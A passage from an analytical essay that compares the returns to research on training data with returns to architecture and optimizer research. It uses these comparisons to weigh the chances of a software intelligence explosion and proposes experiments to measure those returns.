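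However, Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in slope between an older Transformer and a modern one, so small runs should also measure most of the recipe changes between them fairly well. But Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small tests may be more reliable for data work, but no study has compared how reliably they predict large-scale results in the two fields.

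Greenblatt's remark also concerns the growth of effort more than r. If routine tests are enough, AI systems could soon do a lot of research on data, but each doubling of that effort would not necessarily yield more than before. In the experiments with agents, automated curation ran reliably and roughly matched human-designed methods, though the gains from the best selection rules for language models did not clearly persist at 1.3 billion parameters.

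The main argument for flat returns is that most open corpora are selections from one finite crawl. Past gains give some idea of how r has changed, under the made-up assumption that cumulative effort on curation doubled every year:

| Step | Time | Efficiency gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 to RefinedWeb | almost 4 years | about 2x | about 0.25 |
| RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline | 1 year | 4x to 6x | 2 to 2.6 |
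| DCLM's classifier to Reflection AI's | about 2 years | 1.35x | about 0.2 |

The last row covers only a classifier and measures loss, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the table shows a large jump in the middle of the period that a single r fitted to the whole period doesn't show. A forecaster would predict an explosion from data selection alone using only the middle row, but slow progress using either of the others.

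Recipe research also uses up its easiest gains. Tadepalli gives one example from each field, removing duplicate text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training tokens. Researchers can make each discovery only once. Changes to the Transformer since 2017 gave only a small combined gain in tests by Gundlach and colleagues. The limited supply of web text is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from data selection, but it doesn't show that they diminish faster than returns from recipe research.

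Correcting for fit to benchmarks weakens the case for data somewhat further. In the Apple study, targeting the benchmarks used for scoring multiplied the gain by about 1.5. Dividing the 12.0x by the same factor leaves 8x and lowers r with tenfold effort from 1.08 to 0.90. Benchmark fit would have to account for a factor of 3.2 to remove data's whole advantage at equal effort. That is a larger effect than the Apple study suggests, but the study tested different datasets, so the correction is only a rough guide.

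### New collection

Collecting new text doesn't depend on the old crawl. Developers can extract text from neglected sources, such as PDF files, or pay experts to write examples. The recipe-by-corpus experiment provides little evidence about the value of this work, because its runs were so short that even the smallest corpus had enough text.

In data collection, extra effort mostly produces more material instead of better methods. A second thousand expert answers costs about as much as the first thousand, and it adds less if it covers the same subjects. New sources may be worth much more than additional text from old ones, but the web grows by only about 3% a year. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that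 outperform them.

Even if data collection has given steep returns in the past, automated researchers might not be able to repeat them. They can find, clean and sort existing documents faster, but they can't make doctors write examples much faster or get a year's worth of new web pages in a week. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, data is a separate input to AI capabilities and can become a bottleneck even while algorithms keep improving. A better filter could give the same compute multiplier as a new archive of documents, but automated researchers could develop only the filter without outside material.

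### Generation

The supply of synthetic data and training environments isn't fixed, which is the best reason to expect steeper returns from data in future. Ho and Whitfill write that an intelligence explosion might be less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data. They add in a note that an explosion would still be possible, because AI systems could improve data themselves by checking and filtering it, writing more varied problems and helping to build training environments.

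Returns to synthetic data can diminish even if the supply is unlimited. In DatologyAI's long training runs, the gains from rewriting data in a single style leveled off, so the return on research effort depends on continually finding new kinds of useful material.

Synthetic data generation can speed itself up only if better models also produce better training data. Rephrasing doesn't seem to meet this condition, since the benefit of using larger generators soon leveled off. Reasoning data looks more promising, since s1 improved greatly when its examples came from a better teacher model.

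But the developer of the best model has no stronger teacher to copy. This limit affects any forecast that extrapolates from models such as phi-1, but not the 12.0x, because the corpora behind that figure contain no synthetic text.

A model can still improve by training on its own output if something else checks that output. Software can do this for code and many mathematical answers. Chan and colleagues expect such feedback to be fast in AI research, where agents can test a change and see the result. In biology and other experimental subjects, feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Returns to generating synthetic data could therefore be steep in some subjects and flat in others, and an average over benchmarks would depend on which subjects they cover.

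With a fixed stock of chips, generating more synthetic text also leaves fewer chips for training models or running automated researchers. Counting this compute as part of research effort would lower r for generation, but by less if many training runs share the text.

### Scale-dependent gains when compute is fixed

Filtering gains may shrink in very large runs, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. This difference seems to favor architecture and optimizer research, but it matters mainly for forecasts where training compute keeps growing. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens without such growth. With compute fixed, training runs would stay roughly the same length, so developers would not need to loosen their filters unless they chose to train smaller models on more text. The Transformer's advantage would also stop growing.

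In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that data could avoid one of the main limits on a software intelligence explosion. If most past algorithmic gains came from running a few inventions at ever larger scale, automated researchers with fixed compute could not repeat them. Better data, especially better training environments, might still raise capabilities without larger runs. But he adds that gains from data could also depend on scale, and he thinks compute bottlenecks are strong enough to make an explosion unlikely overall.

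The evidence on filtering partly supports Ho, since classifiers and whole pipelines save compute even in small runs. But many recipe changes do so too, including better optimizers and normalization. His argument therefore favors data only over the few architectures whose benefit depends on scale, not over recipe research in general. It also covers only how much a discovery is worth at a given scale, while r depends on both that and whether researchers keep making such discoveries.

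The comparison becomes harder if training compute keeps growing. An architecture with a steeper scaling curve then yields a larger multiplier each year without further research, and an analyst who ignores this will credit the increase to recent effort. The multiplier from a fixed data filter can instead fall as compute grows, which can hide researchers' progress on better filters. Measuring the returns to either field therefore requires testing old and new methods at the same compute budget, ideally at several budgets.

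### Measuring r for each field

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that measure how much of progress comes from data, and others that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much they discover. A combined experiment could assign similar teams, or copies of the same agent, to improve either the data or the architecture and optimizer of one model. Both groups would get equal compute, and the experiment would be run at several levels of effort. It would show which kind of research yields more per additional unit of effort, as long as the final tests include benchmarks that neither group has seen.

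A curve of an agent's scores against rounds of work would mainly show how quickly the agent exploits what the field already knows. It would not measure r directly, because r depends on all past effort. An agent that works for twenty rounds instead of ten has doubled its own effort but added almost nothing to the human research it started from. If a field has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years, another 100 increase the total by 1%, and with an r of 1 they should raise efficiency by only 1%.

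Companies' own records would be more useful. A company could apply the formula directly if it had each field's cumulative staff time and experimental compute, and the multipliers each field achieved at a fixed budget. It could also record curation, collection and generation separately. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.
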